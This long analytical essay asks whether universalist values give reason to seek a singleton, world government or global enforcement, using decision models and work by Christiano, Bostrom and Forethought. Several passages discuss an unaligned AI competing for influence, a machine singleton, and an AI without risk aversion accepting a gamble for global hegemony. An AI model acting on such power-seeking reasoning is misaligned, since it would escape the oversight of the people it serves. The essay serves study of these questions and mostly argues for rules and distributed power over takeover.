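# Do universalist values give reason to seek a singleton or global enforcement?

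## What are universalist values, and what would global enforcement be?

Some people care about what happens everywhere, not only in the places they control. Political philosophers have long debated whether humankind should live under one common authority, and writers on the long-term future have asked whether people with such wide concerns have a special reason to want one. Suppose that people have settled many star systems and that one group holds a tenth of all settled space. No rival can take its territory, and it has ended cruelty there, but it knows that cruelty is common in the other nine tenths. Most of what the group cares about is still going badly, which might give it a reason to want a common authority.

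*Beyond Existential Risk* argues, as one of its main points, that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-term future might go. The group in the example has universalist values, which give weight to what happens everywhere, no matter who is in control there. Parochial values give weight only to one's own group, territory or share of resources. Most people presumably have some of each, but a group with purely parochial values would have no complaint in the same position.

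"Universalist" can also describe values that are very common across the universe. Finnveden uses it this way in *Implications of ECL*, a post about cooperation with very distant civilisations, and calls values about far-off places "universe-wide". A wish that every planet should keep some wilderness covers the whole universe even if only one person has it. The case for enforcement depends on what a value covers, so that is the sense that matters here.

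### Scope, shape and strength

A value's scope is what it covers, and its shape is how much better things become, by that value's standard, as more resources go towards it. If a value is linear, each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last. If it is satiable, a limited amount of resources nearly satisfies it. If it is all-or-nothing, only complete success counts, as with a demand that nobody anywhere be a slave.

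Scale matters enormously under linear values, because a person who holds them can judge each region separately and add up the results. Forethought's *Better Futures* estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future, if the other galaxies were put to no especially good use.

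How satiable values behave in practice depends on what the ceiling applies to. Suppose someone thinks that the value of the whole universe has an upper limit. Write G for all the good in the universe, Δ for whatever humanity adds, and f for a curve that flattens out towards the limit. Since Δ is tiny beside G, the difference f(G + Δ) − f(G) is very nearly f′(G) × Δ, which is linear in Δ, so in practice this person has linear values. If the ceiling instead applies to the difference that humanity itself makes, it could be low enough to reach.

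A view with a low ceiling on the value of good things can still be hard to satisfy, depending on how it treats bad things. If it limits goods and bads separately and then adds the two, the goods soon reach their ceiling, where more resources add nothing, while even a small amount of bad still subtracts. On Forethought's model of such a view, using one unit of resources in 10²² for bad ends is enough to keep the future from being "mostly great", meaning more than halfway from extinction to the best feasible future. Someone with this view would be easily satisfied about happiness but would come close to holding an all-or-nothing value about cruelty.

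A value's scope is independent of its shape, so wanting unlimited resources is not a sign of universalist values. Someone who wants as many copies of himself as possible has a parochial value with a linear shape, and could want every galaxy to make them. A person who wants an endangered language to survive somewhere, no matter in whose territory, has a universalist value that a single village could satisfy.

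Strength is how much a value counts against a person's other values, and it is separate from scope and shape. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), people care a thousand times more about simulations of themselves than about flourishing civilisations that everyone values a little. The concern for flourishing civilisations is wide in scope and linear in shape, but weak. Very rich people soon satisfy their satiable wants, though, so even weak linear values can come to direct most of their spending.

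### Why keeping one's share may not be enough

The group in the opening case was safe by stipulation. The strategy-stealing assumption, an idea from AI safety, concerns whether real groups could expect to keep their shares. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals are not those of the people around it, controls 1%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together should expect 99%. Christiano took this argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor.

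The argument depends on the assumption that, for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to use the influence for. The same reasoning extends to any groups with different values. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, gave the example of a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian does everything the machine does until the end, and then builds something other than paperclips.

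Groups cannot always copy each other's strategies, partly because they differ in size. A group can favour partners who share its values, but this helps a rare set of values less than a common one, so a majority can copy such a strategy from a minority but not the reverse. Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, one of which is that people care about things besides the long run. If the AI in the example spent everything on future influence and humans spent a tenth of what they have, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Carlsmith added "locust-like" values, whose holders want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. They might grow faster than anyone who wants to keep the resources for some purpose. Groups that will not lie or steal also cannot copy every strategy of groups that will. Christiano concluded that the assumption is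 not really true, but is a good enough approximation to reason from.

Suppose, though, that it were exactly true. It would then guarantee each group its share and nothing more. Let s be a group's share of resources, let a be the value, by the group's own lights, of each unit it uses itself, and let b be the value, again by its own lights, of each unit that others use. For a group with linear universalist values the total is

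V = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

A parochial group counts only the first term. If the group in the opening case has a tenth of everything, then s = 0.1. We can set a = 1, and b = −1 because the others use their resources cruelly. The parochial total is then 0.1. The universalist total is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and perfect strategy-stealing would keep it at −0.8 for ever. If the others used their resources in ways the group found worthless but harmless, b and therefore the second term would be zero, and the two kinds of group would be in the same position.

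The formula also shows that a universalist group can improve matters either by enlarging its share or by changing what others do with theirs.

Christiano doubted that powerful agents would each end up ruling a slice of the universe independently, partly because they may have what he called "meddling preferences", preferences about what others do with their own slices. Universalist values regularly produce such preferences, but parochial values can too. For example, a group that cares only about its own standing may want its rival to own less.

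Meddling preferences can be a weakness in bargaining. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob cared only about his own share, the threat would not work. This is one more way for strategy-stealing to fail, because Bob cannot make the same threat to Alice. A universalist group may therefore be unable to count on keeping even the share it would have under the strategy-stealing assumption.

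Besides copying, a majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad, as Christiano pointed out. This option leads directly to the idea of enforcement, though a group with a tenth of the resources would need allies to form a majority.

### What counts as a singleton

The most far-reaching form of enforcement in this literature is the singleton, which Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can at least prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

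The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom even allowed for a singleton with no central office, in the form of a moral code that enforces itself. The code requires its followers to favor others who follow it. Once enough people do so and can monitor one another well enough, outsiders find it in their own interest to join, until everyone has joined. Bostrom counted the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole society does.

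A singleton also doesn't have to interfere much. It could contain many kinds of people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background, so that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, which is the core of Bostrom's case for having one. His main argument against is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

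World government is a narrower idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as all humankind united under one common political authority. Bostrom would not count a government of Earth as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

Global enforcement means rules that bind everyone and are backed by monitoring and sanctions, whether or not one body rules in other matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a plan on these lines for Europe, which the Abbé de Saint-Pierre drew up in 1713. Europe's princes would form a permanent alliance, with a congress to settle all disputes between them. If a prince broke the treaty or ignored a ruling, the congress would declare him a public enemy, and the other members would take up arms against him at common expense. The princes would give up the right to make war and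 peace but would continue to govern their own territories.

### A ladder of arrangements

Several arrangements fall between complete independence and complete control, and they can usefully be ordered by how far outsiders can intervene in a group's own domain.

| Arrangement | Who decides what happens in a group's domain | What outsiders can do if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shares | The group alone | Try to persuade it |
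| Voluntary deals | The group, within any deals it has accepted | Offer it something in return for a change |
| Enforced rules on a few matters | The group, except on the matters the rules cover | Call for sanctions if it breaks a rule |
| A central authority with general powers | The authority, on any matter it takes up | Press the authority for a new law |
| Control by one group | The ruling group | Only what the ruling group allows |

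According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant's ideas span three of these rungs. For the world of his time, he proposed a pacific federation, a voluntary association of free states without state-like power. His ultimate ideal was a world republic, in which free and equal individuals would live under one global sovereign. He condemned universal monarchy, in which one power has overruled all the others, as a despotism that would end in "the graveyard of freedom". In the early fourteenth century, Dante had argued for something close to such a monarchy. He wanted a single monarch who, possessing everything, would covet nothing more and would keep the kings of the earth at peace within their borders.

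A singleton can be the background enforcer on the third rung, the world republic on the fourth or the dictatorship on the fifth. But Bostrom defines a singleton by what it is able to do, so even one that enforces only two or three rules has the power to do much more. In Saint-Pierre's plan, by contrast, the members kept the force behind the rules.

A reason to seek one degree of global control may not be a reason to seek the next. In the opening case, leaving aside the costs and risks of each arrangement for now, an effective ban on cruelty everywhere would raise b from −1 to 0 and the group's total from −0.8 to 0.1. Taking over all of settled space would raise the total further, to 1, so a group with linear values that wants its own positive projects everywhere would still gain from control. If the group instead cares only about cruelty, a is 0 and its total starts at −0.9. The ban would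 raise that total to 0, and taking over all of settled space would leave it there, because the ban already achieves everything the group wants.

Sometimes a group can settle for less than global enforcement. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggested that agents with different values competing for power may all expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a deal in which people with common-sense values, which one galaxy could nearly satisfy, keep the Milky Way, and people who want as much wellbeing as possible get all the other reachable galaxies. Each side gets almost everything it wants without anyone enforcing rules on conduct. The deal works because neither side much minds what the other does with its part. If one side does mind, like the group in the opening case, the deal has to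 cover conduct as well as territory.

A reason for one level of enforcement can also count against the next. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues for a government that can tax people to pay for widely shared moral aims. The same argument supports spreading power widely, because a single ruler with mostly private aims might pay for none of the shared ones.

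## Does caring about every region make total control worth seeking?

In the opening case, successfully taking over all of settled space would have raised the group's total from −0.8 to 1. But the attempt might fail, and the group might lose the one tenth where things were going well.

A small model can weigh that risk. It is a deliberate simplification, made for this question and not taken from the literature.

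### Three options

As before, the group has linear values and controls a share s of all resources. Each unit that it runs itself is worth 1 to it. Each unit that others run is worth v, which is less than 1 and may be negative. If the group keeps its share, its total is

s + (1 − s)v.

The group can instead enter a contest for everything, which it wins with probability p. If it wins, the total is 1. If it loses, others run everything and the total is v. The contest is therefore worth, on average,

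p + (1 − p)v.

The contest is worth (p − s)(1 − v) more than what the group already has. Since v is less than 1, the contest is better when p is greater than s and worse when p is less than s. When p equals s, the two options are equally good, even if v is negative. In the opening case, where v is −1, a one-in-ten chance of everything is worth −0.8, the same as what the group already has.

Winning control would let the group improve regions where things are going badly, but a failed bid hands its own region to the people running those regions. When p equals s, the two effects cancel out. A parochial group, which values others' regions at 0, would also compare p with s, so universal concern by itself changes only the size of the stakes. The stakes are 1 − v, which is 0.8 for a universalist group with v = 0.2 and 1 for a parochial group. If the universalist group finds what others are doing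 fairly worthwhile, it has less to gain from winning than the parochial group does.

Fighting also destroys value. With s = 0.1 and v = 0.2, keeping the share gives 0.28, and so does a contest that destroys nothing and that the group has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the contest destroys a fifth of all value no matter who wins, fighting is better only when the chance of winning, p, is above about 0.19, nearly twice the group's share. A parochial group in the same position would need only 0.125, because it doesn't care what the fighting destroys elsewhere.

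The effect reverses if v is low enough. With v = −0.2 and s = 0.1, the group's total is −0.08, so it considers the world as a whole slightly worse than nothing. If a war shrank everything by a fifth, good and bad alike, the group would consider that a small improvement, and a bid for control would be worth making even at odds of 0.09. Christiano listed a related problem, recklessness, among the ways strategy-stealing can fail. Agents who don't care whether the world is destroyed can take risks that cautious agents can't copy. But real wars tend to add cruelty, which would raise the required odds again.

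The group's third option is a rule. Suppose that v is −0.2 and that an enforced rule stops others from doing what the group objects to, so that v rises to 0. The group's total goes from −0.08 to 0.10. If v′ is the value of others' regions under the rule, the gain is

(1 − s)(v′ − v),

less whatever the rule costs the group at home. Here the gain is 0.18 before costs. The group's own region is worth only 0.1, so even a rule that made this region worthless would leave the group better off than before. To do as well by bidding for control, it would need a 25% chance of winning a contest that destroyed nothing.

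Small groups gain the most from such rules, because most of what they care about happens in regions they don't control. A group with nine tenths of everything would gain only 0.02 from the same rule. But small groups are also the least able to get a rule adopted, and the availability of one is an assumption of the model. Still, a group may keep its share if it campaigns for a rule and fails, whereas it would lose that share in a failed bid for control. Deals with the other groups can also raise v, though the group must give something up in return.

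Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a similar choice for one person, who might conclude that she should seek as much power as she can because few others will ever share her values. Suppose first that people's values never converge. She has a billionth of all power, and by her values the future is on track to be a hundred-millionth as good as it would be if she had all of it. By seeking power all her life, she might increase her power a hundredfold and so raise the future's value to a millionth of what it would be if she had all power.

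Now suppose a reasonably high fraction of people would come to accept the correct moral view and act on it. Suppose also that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that if it survives it will achieve 10% of the value it could. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would then add a millionth of the best possible value, about as much as the lifetime of power-seeking did. Forethought thinks one person can do better than that. The comparison treats the best future as equally important in both cases. Forethought accepts that someone sure of the first case would have an argument for seeking power, though other arguments might count against it. In the model, v is much higher in the second case, and there is more to gain by improving what everyone does than by replacing them.

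### How the shape of the values changes the choice

All of this assumed linear values. For satiable values, we can use the square root of the group's share, and suppose for now that the group gets nothing from others' regions. A guaranteed tenth of everything is then worth about 0.32, while a one-in-ten chance of everything is still worth 0.1. Bidding for everything is better than keeping a tenth only if the group's chance of winning is above about 0.32.

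Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why a project far ahead of its rivals might still not form a singleton. A state would usually rather keep its territory than stake all of it on a 10% chance of having ten times as much. Bostrom also cites uncertainty, the costs of a takeover, and the fact that people often follow decision rules that don't maximise anything. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about the book, applied the point to the early years of nuclear weapons. The commenter thought the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, but that an AI without risk aversion might accept one.

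Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals made before or soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, works through a larger gamble. In it, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each side considers every tenfold increase in its resources equally good. The gamble is then only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each side 5,000. On that assumption, even a side with a 92% chance of winning should accept half.

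The result depends heavily on the curve. With a square root instead of Forethought's logarithm, the same gamble is worth about 2,550 guaranteed units, and a side should refuse an even split once its chance of winning passes 70%. With linear values, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, almost the same as the split.

If others' regions are worth something, universal concern makes a group with satiable values slightly more willing to bid for total control. Suppose v is 0.2 again and we take the square root of the group's whole total. Keeping a tenth is now worth 0.53, and losing everything is still worth 0.45. The bid is worth making once p is above about 0.15, instead of 0.32, because defeat is less bad.

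Many people probably hold a mixed view, in which good things have diminishing returns and bad things do not. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* supports the part about bad things with a thought experiment. Someone can either let the future become a vast hell or use a technology that will probably end civilisation painlessly but may make the hell ten times larger. It seems fairly plausible that they should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below a tenth, which implies that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad.

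As the same essay points out, a share of resources may then be enough only if other groups don't produce bad things. In the model, we can represent this by taking the square root of the group's own share and subtracting 0.2 times the share that others run. A tenth of everything is then worth about 0.14, while a bid for total control with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth −0.08. If the group keeps its tenth and a rule ends the bad things, the outcome is worth 0.32. A group with these values therefore has good reason to want the rule and little reason to seek control.

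All-or-nothing values give a different result. Suppose a group wants there to be no torture anywhere, and others will go on torturing people. Then a share is worth 0 to the group, a contest is worth p because the group can end torture if it wins, and a rule against torture that everyone obeys is worth 1. If its only options are a share and a contest, the group should therefore prefer the contest, even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning.

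| Values | Keeping a tenth | A one-in-ten bid for everything | A rule that everyone obeys | Odds needed for a bid to beat a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, v = −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.10 | Above 0.10 |
| Satiable, indifferent to others' regions | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 | Above 0.32 |
| Satiable about good things, linear about bad | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.32 | Above 0.28 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | Any above 0 |

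In the discussion under Grace's post, Sebastian Hagen argued on roughly these grounds that forming a singleton need not be selfish, since ultimate control greatly helps someone who wants to guarantee "no murder" or "no extensive torture". The table gives this some support, but the group needs only the power to enforce one prohibition. A rule is the better choice if it is more likely than a bid for control to succeed completely.

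If only complete success counts, though, a rule that prevents 99% of torture is worth nothing, and so is a global ruler who misses one case. If torture during the contest for control counts too, a war for control has failed as soon as anyone tortures a prisoner. Most people who say that torture must never happen would still be glad to prevent nearly all of it, so their values are closer to the linear row.

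Some values have increasing returns. Tomasik gave the example of an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so the agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. A group with the same values and a tenth of all matter would risk its share for any chance above 1% of getting everything. Tomasik thought that such agents are rare.

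Control can also have increasing returns for practical reasons. If independent groups each spend a fifth of their resources on defence against one another, a single controller could use those resources better. With s = 0.1 and v = 0.2, a bid that destroyed nothing would then be worth making with only a 0.03 chance of success. An enforced agreement to disarm would save the same resources.

Even where returns to influence increase, groups have a reason to gamble but not necessarily to fight. Christiano suggested that people could concentrate influence through lotteries. Ten groups with equal shares could stake them all on one draw, and each would have a one-in-ten chance of winning all the influence without a war, provided that the losers kept their word.

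### When a group's chances differ from its share

The comparison so far depends on p being close to s. Tomasik thought each side's odds might be roughly proportional to its resources, including political and cultural ones, and to its potential for growth. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* studies the question formally. In a unit-sum game, the players' actions determine how a fixed total is divided among them. The division can also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric, meaning that players who swap actions also swap payoffs. A coalition is a set of players who plan together.

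Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least that fraction of the total on average if it knows how the other side chooses its actions. Suppose a tenth of the players try to take everything and the other nine tenths unite against them. The majority can split into nine groups the size of the minority and copy its method, like the 99 groups in Christiano's example, so the minority can expect no more than a tenth of the total. Under these conditions, p cannot exceed s.

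Minorities have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player picks a number, and the players who picked the most popular number split the total equally. A majority coalition can choose a number at random and all pick it. If there are 100 numbers, each outsider has a 1% chance of matching, and the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the total. A group with 60% of the players could expect at least 99%. If real contests were like this, a majority with linear values would have reason to try for total control, and a minority could not rely on keeping its share.

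Taylor's guarantee also doesn't ensure that every majority gets a proportional share. A commenter on the post noted that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the total, which leaves half for little more than a third of the players. Copying may also be hard in practice because, as Taylor pointed out, the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as a group's location.

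Real contests also don't have a fixed total. In another of Christiano's examples, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and the other 99% can't make the same threat. If the threat worked, the minority's share would rise from 1% to 50%. A universalist group is usually badly placed to make such threats. With s = 0.1 and v = 0.2, it would lose 0.28 by carrying one out, while a parochial group with the same share would lose only 0.1.

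Small groups have sometimes won far more than their size would suggest. A commenter on Grace's post mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spanish, and that disease had done much of the damage. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano described how a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if its resources, such as the capacity for AI research, suddenly became much more important. He thought this fairly unlikely, and thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. A group that did have such an opportunity would have a p far above its s, so on linear values a bid would be worthwhile in the model, for a parochial group as well as a universalist one.

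### When the share is not safe

Another assumption in the model is that others' regions are worth v whether they have many owners or one. This is right on average if each rival would run everything as it now runs its own part, and has a chance of winning in proportion to its share. But a sole ruler no longer has to bargain with anyone, and might do worse. If w is the value of everything under a rival who has won, then with s = 0.1, v = 0.2 and w = 0, a bid is worthwhile only if the group's chance of winning is above 0.28. If the likely winner is unusually good, and w is 0.4, the group would be better off losing to that rival than keeping its share.

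The comparison changes if someone is going to take everything whatever the group does. Staying out of the contest then gives w, and entering gives p + (1 − p)w. If w is below 1 and one more competitor doesn't make the contest more destructive, entering is better at any chance of winning above zero. Forethought's example of the United States and China starts from this assumption, since both sides expect one of them to win decisively unless they make a deal. In this case both universalist and parochial groups have a reason to seek control, but a reliable ban on takeovers would remove it.

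A share can also shrink without a contest. The political scientist James Fearon modelled bargaining between two states over things such as territory, where each concession weakens a state in later bargaining. One state's holdings shrank through a series of small concessions, without war. This result required that neither state liked risk for its own sake, that the states could divide the territory as finely as they wished, and that the odds of winning a war changed smoothly with territory. Fearon noted that a mountain range might break the last condition, because a foothold on the far side could change the odds abruptly.

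Robert Powell (2006) argued that some bargain is better for both sides than war even when they can't divide the thing in dispute. But bargaining can fail when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, because the rising side can't commit to honouring today's bargain once it is stronger. A group that expects to decline may then want to fight while its odds are still good. For such a group, the value of waiting is whatever it will have left after the decline, rather than s + (1 − s)v.

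### Not knowing the odds

A group will rarely know p or v precisely. If its values are linear and its errors about the two are unrelated, it can use its average estimates. But the errors may well be related, because ruthless rivals are both harder to beat and worse at running things. Suppose a group with a tenth of everything thinks two cases equally likely. In one, its rivals are mild, p is 0.15 and v is 0.6. In the other, they are ruthless, p is 0.05 and v is −0.2. With the averages, 0.1 and 0.2, a bid that used up and destroyed nothing would seem exactly as good as keeping the share. Calculating each case separately and then averaging the results shows that the bid is worse by 0.02, because the group is more likely to win against mild rivals, and it gains less by beating them.

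The group may also be wrong about what it values, and it would have more opportunity to discover this with a share than after a failed bid for total control.

Overconfidence is a more ordinary danger. Tomasik suggested that opposing sides may fail to compromise because each overrates its own effectiveness. If ten equal groups each believe they have a 20% chance of winning everything, their estimates add up to 200%, so they can't all be right. With v = 0.2 and a contest that destroys a fifth of all value, a 20% chance just makes a bid look worthwhile. If the real chance is 10%, the bid is worth only 0.224, less than the 0.28 the group gave up.

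## Why might widely shared aims need compulsory contributions?

In the model, other groups wanted things that the universalist group did not, so it had to defeat them, restrain them or make a deal with them. But people who disagree about most things may still share an aim and neglect it because each cares more about something else. Compulsory contributions to that aim might then give all of them more of what they want.

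Milton Friedman, an economist who opposed most government programmes, made this argument about poverty in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and its relief benefited him, but that he benefited equally no matter who paid. We might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but Friedman thought this much harder in large, impersonal ones. He therefore accepted that governments should relieve poverty, though he regretted replacing voluntary action with compulsion.

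Hochman and Rodgers (1969) turned the argument into formal economics in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more money, a transfer from Mutt to Jeff can leave both of them better off. If they were the only two people, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. With many people in Mutt's position, each can "free-ride" by leaving the giving to the others. Hochman and Rodgers suggested that the temptation to free-ride might be the basic reason for having governments.

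In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano calls such an aim a moral public good, meaning something many people want to exist for moral reasons. He imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. An extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble gives each peasant only a millionth of the weight he gives himself, so to him giving a dollar away is only a hundredth as good as keeping it. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive $1,000 for each dollar he loses, so to him the tax is ten times as good as keeping his dollar.

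The benefit shrinks as the tax rises and the peasants become less poor. If the king taxes all incomes at one rate and divides the money equally, the nobles do best at a rate of about 45%, and they prefer any rate up to about 90% to no tax at all. A commenter on the post gave a general formula for this upper limit. It gives zero if there are a billion peasants for every noble and each noble is a billion times as rich as a peasant, so that the nobles start with only half of all income.

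### Ten billion owners

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, applies the idea to the long-term future. In its main example, the world has $100 trillion to spend and 10 billion people, who can buy three kinds of things at a dollar a unit. Basics are things like food and shelter. Private projects, such as simulations of oneself, matter only to the person who buys them. The shared good, which might be new and flourishing civilisations, matters a little to everyone. Each person's utility, meaning how well things go by that person's own standards, is

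u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is what the person spends on basics, y is what they spend on private projects, and g is what everyone combined spends on the shared good. The last two terms are linear, so a dollar spent on private projects is always worth 5 billion times as much to the person as a dollar spent on the shared good.

Suppose first that one person owns everything. Once the owner has spent x dollars on basics, an extra dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. The owner therefore spends $400 on basics and everything else on private projects. The owner spends nothing on the shared good, because a dollar spent on it is never worth more than 5 × 10⁻¹².

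If the 10 billion people instead have $10,000 each and act separately, each makes the same calculation. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects, and the shared good still gets nothing.

Now suppose they can all agree to contribute equal amounts. For each dollar a person gives up, the shared good receives $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar spent on private projects, so everyone stops spending on them. They also cut their spending on basics to $100, the point at which another dollar of basics would be worth 0.05. Each person contributes the remaining $9,900, and the shared good gets $99 trillion.

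| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | All the rest of the $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners contributing together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

By the same formula, each person's utility is 260 if everyone acts separately and 505 if everyone contributes. But someone who kept all their money while everyone else contributed would have a utility of 755, because losing one contribution makes almost no difference to the shared good. Everyone prefers the agreement to no agreement, but would most like to be the only one exempt from it. If everyone acts on that second preference, each person's utility returns to 260.

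The agreement also needs a great many contributors. With only 4 billion, each dollar given up would bring a benefit of 0.02, less than the value of a private project, so even perfectly coordinated owners would not fund the shared good. Fewer contributors would be enough if people cared more about the shared good. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will care a few thousand or a few million times more about private goods than about shared ones, and somewhat plausible that they will care a few billion times more.

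Taxes within each country might not solve the problem. Suppose the world in the example consists of ten countries with a billion people each, and one country leaves the worldwide scheme. Acting alone, it would spend nothing on the shared good, while the other nine would still find it worthwhile to contribute and would raise about $89 trillion. People in the country that left would have a utility of about 704, while those in the other nine would fall to about 456. Each country therefore has an incentive to leave, just as each person did. But ten governments can watch one another and bargain far more easily than 10 billion people can, and Forethought would accept a small number of governments instead of one.

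Christiano made a similar point about foreign aid. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send abroad about 10% of what it redistributes, though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. A commenter on his post objected that governments have put far more effort into agreements on pollution and weapons than into ones on aid, which suggests that most people don't care very much about global poverty. Another commenter pointed out that rich countries do share an aid target, 0.7% of national income. Christiano thought that international coordination is weak on most subjects, so its weakness on aid is little evidence about what people want.

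### Why voluntary contracts may fail

If everyone gains from contributing, perhaps they could simply sign a contract. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect AI to make bargaining much easier. They expect this to help solve problems such as pollution, because they regard effects on third parties as the result of failed bargains. Forethought was also optimistic about contracts at first, but came to doubt that they would work for moral public goods.

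The obvious tool is an assurance contract, in which people promise to contribute if enough others do the same. If the contract takes effect only when everybody signs, nobody can free-ride, because any refusal cancels it. But someone might refuse out of irrationality, or because the organisers misjudged what that person wanted. With 10 billion people, even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the contract would have about a one-in-22,000 chance of taking effect.

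A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is less fragile, but it lets people free-ride again. Forethought modelled a group of 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays a dollar. With exactly 900 signers, the shared good gets $900, which is worth $9 to each person in the group, so signers gain $8 and non-signers gain $9.

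Signing helps a person only if exactly 899 others sign. If more do, the contract takes effect anyway and the person has wasted a dollar. If fewer do, nothing happens. In the equilibrium that Forethought calculated, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, at which the possible gain from signing balances the risk of wasting a dollar. The contract then takes effect only about 33% of the time. Making bargaining easier would not help, because signing already takes no effort and nobody can break the deal.

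In one of the other equilibria, exactly 900 people sign, and each knows that the contract would fail without them. But people would first have to settle which 100 benefit from the shared good without contributing, and after that a single refusal would end the deal.

Larger groups do better if the gains are big enough. If 100 million people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.1% of a dollar of private spending, the contract takes effect 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, the chance falls to 0.001%, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them.

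Forethought considered having organisers pay signers a small amount if the contract fails, but this does little to discourage people who hope it will succeed without them. It also considered quadratic funding, which attracts donors by matching their gifts, but it's unclear who would supply the matching money without taxes. Economists have also proved that certain kinds of one-shot voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone contributes. The proof does not cover schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, and Forethought spent less time on these.

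Even perfectly rational people whose values are open to inspection might be able to avoid contributing. Someone who expects to receive an offer could first change their values so that they no longer care about the shared good. The organisers would then leave them out, because they'd refuse to pay, and the others would fund what that person originally wanted. If everybody does this, nobody is left to fund it. The organisers could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever cared, but people might change their values before the organisers made that promise.

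Selection could have a similar effect even if nobody changes their values on purpose. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an AI that limits what its user can do, so that others can rely on the user to cooperate. People who cooperate only when others do start to cooperate, but selfish people gain more, and over time the share of cooperators falls until nobody uses the technology. In the model, cooperation can survive if people are free to refuse to deal with one another. Refusal would not stop a non-contributor from benefiting from a moral public good. People could refuse to trade with non-contributors in other matters, but that would already be a sanction.

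Forethought is also fairly pessimistic about social norms, because social pressure probably works best in communities of at most a few thousand people. Norms may still help a government collect taxes. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) models citizens who judge an action partly by what would happen if everyone did it, which makes them more willing to pay tax. In the model, when this morality is strong, even a self-interested elite can choose to provide moderately valuable public goods, because citizens will then pay more tax.

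### A government that can tax

This is why Forethought tentatively favours widely distributed power together with a government that can tax people for shared aims they vote for. A single owner would have no partners to share the cost with, and millions of independent territories could not make one another pay. Forethought sees another possible route in cooperation between distant agents who reason alike but have no contact. This would work without enforcement, even under a dictator, but only if people accept an unusual theory of rational choice.

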